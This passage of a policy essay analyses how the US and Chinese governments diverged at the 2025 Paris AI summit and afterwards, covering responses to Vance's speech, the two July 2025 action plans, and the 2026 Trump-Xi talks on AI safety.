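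The two governments also differed in how they treated their own companies. By early 2025, China required providers of public generative AI services to register them and pass a security assessment. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked the Biden order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Beijing was much more willing to restrict its own industry, but its rules were mostly about content, so they do not show that it took severe risks more seriously.

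The two governments would also disagree about the UN even if everyone agreed which country was ahead. China could accept a UN institution for AI while trailing the United States, and might be more eager for one because it was behind. A US government with a secure lead could still refuse to let the UN set rules for American companies.

DGA Group also rightly saw the pattern of signatures as a sign that cooperation between governments was fragmenting, but the United States and China had already split over the Seoul texts. The main change in Paris was which of them did not sign.

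### Whether Vance corrected an overcautious agenda

The R Street Institute thought Vance had corrected a mistake. It described the earlier summits as "pessimistic and foreboding", said activists had used them to try to slow or pause AI, and called the Biden administration's policy "fundamentally fear-based". It also argued that if Europe burdens American companies with rules, autocratic governments will fill the gap with their own technology.

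This account's history is weak. Some campaigners wanted a pause, but the governments at Bletchley and Seoul never agreed to one and asked companies only for voluntary commitments. France had also turned the summit away from safety long before Vance arrived. He argued for the shift more forcefully and also attacked European regulation, which France had not wanted him to do.

Some people who welcomed the change had quite different politics. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) thought the press had paid too much attention to the supposed triumph of innovation over regulation. He considered the retreat from the AI safety agenda the lasting result, and a good one. Tasioulas and colleagues at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI were also glad to hear less about existential threats, because they wanted governments to concentrate on human rights, sustainability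 and the future of work.

The Oxford scholars concluded that Vance's own aims called for more regulation. Stopping big companies from entrenching themselves would take antitrust enforcement, which the scholars doubted the Trump administration would provide. Ensuring that AI raises wages instead of replacing workers would take strong labour protections, including unions that can influence how employers use it. This objection damages R Street's reading more than a defence of Bletchley would, because the scholars accept Vance's stated aims but dispute that less regulation would achieve them.

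Later events also count against the idea that the earlier agenda was too cautious. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment reported that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, was warning of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. Cybersecurity was one of the two fields that most worried the governments at Bletchley. R Street could answer that nobody needed the EU's rules to notice this danger, and that defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Both points are fair, and the new models do not justify every rule Vance criticised, but they make it harder to defend how little of his speech he spent on safety.

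### Amodei's "missed opportunity"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fits neither camp. In his statement on the summit's closing day, he called for democracies to lead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it to gain military dominance. He also asked governments to pay more attention to who can buy chips and the machines that make them, which was close to what Vance had promised that morning.

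Amodei also wanted governments to address dangers that Vance had left out. He worried that small groups could use AI to help make biological or chemical weapons, and that powerful systems could act dangerously on their own. He asked governments to make companies be open about their safety plans. He thought this was urgent because AI might match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027.

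His company had a commercial interest in part of this, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. His two aims can also conflict. A country racing to stay ahead has less time for safety work, and treating China as an opponent makes it harder to reach agreement on shared dangers. The usual answer is that a secure lead gives the leading country time to be careful. It could, but only if that country chose to slow down when it mattered, and Vance gave no sign in Paris that the United States would.

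### The two plans of July 2025

Both governments published fuller plans within six months of the summit. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, subtitled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* three days later at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Much of the American plan repeats Vance's speech in more detail. The administration promised to remove regulations, build data centres and power supplies, and sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. It also wanted stricter enforcement of export controls. In a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", it accused bodies including the UN, the OECD and the G7 of favouring burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct. So by July 2025 the US objection to much international AI governance was official policy and no longer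 had to be inferred from press reports.

The safety content, none of which Vance had mentioned in Paris, is more surprising. The administration accepted that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigned the renamed safety institute to evaluate models for these dangers. It also called for research into how models work and how to control them, and said federally funded laboratories should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

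China's thirteen-point plan is closer to the Paris statement. The government again backed the UN as the main channel for AI governance, supported the scientific panel, the global dialogue and open-source AI, and promised to help developing countries with computing power and training. In one point, on safety, China called for risk assessments, a testing system, management of AI by level of risk, and the sharing of information about threats. It did not single out biological weapons or explain how people might lose control of a model.

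The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, published a more specific plan for severe risk than China, which had signed. This is the best evidence against treating the signatures as a measure of concern. The difference should not be exaggerated, because the American measures were mostly recommendations to federal agencies and placed few new duties on AI companies. The Chinese plan was also written for an international audience, and China dealt with severe risks in more detail in domestic documents.

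On the other four points, both governments still held the positions they took in Paris. The US wanted rules that helped its companies, distrusted the UN, shared technology with friendly countries and made no binding promises to other governments. China supported the UN, offered AI to everyone and kept its commitments general.

### The Beijing meeting of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. AI talks between the two governments had stalled since the 2024 Geneva meeting, and the new models' ability to find security flaws had given both a reason to restart them.

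Little has been published about what Trump and Xi agreed. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). When a Fox News interviewer asked whether there was any agreement, he said they had talked about it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

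Bessent was more definite. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". This risk was the concern the two governments most clearly shared. It let them discuss dangerous AI without accusing each other, which had been impossible on Vance's terms in Paris.

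China made the only formal announcement. On 19 May its foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers subjects from aircraft to beef but does not mention AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* also notes that Washington issued no matching statement. As in Paris, Beijing was keener than Washington to be seen agreeing. No joint text on AI was published, so the only evidence for Bessent's protocol was his own statement.

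Each side explained the talks in a way that flattered itself. Bessent said that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because the United States was "in the lead", and that the United States would put American values into its models' safety practices and "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects these remarks and describes them as an attempt to set global norms. Asia Times (2026) reported that by September Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington had asked for talks because it feared falling behind. The talks can be explained without either account, since both countries had banks and power grids that criminals could attack.

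American warnings about theft continued alongside the diplomacy. Shortly before the visit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). His memo was about distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. This accusation was more precise than Vance's, and American companies could support it with records of how people used their models.

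On chips, the administration had moved away from Vance's promise to close adversaries' pathways to advanced AI. According to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University, it had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip though no longer the best, to about ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to 75,000. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, partly because Beijing was wary. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which, according to the Fudan analysis, had raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Vance had similarly warned other countries that a foreign supplier might infiltrate their infrastructure.

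Both governments announced the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. But in the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term.

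Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is accurate, the agreement goes further than the promise Xi made with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

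These talks narrow the possible explanations of American conduct in Paris. The Trump administration was willing to discuss severe risks with China, provided the two governments did so directly and no international body set the rules. But it may have changed its mind about the risks between February 2025 and May 2026, as models improved. Its view of who should have the technology changed less. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the things that could upset relations after Shenzhen.
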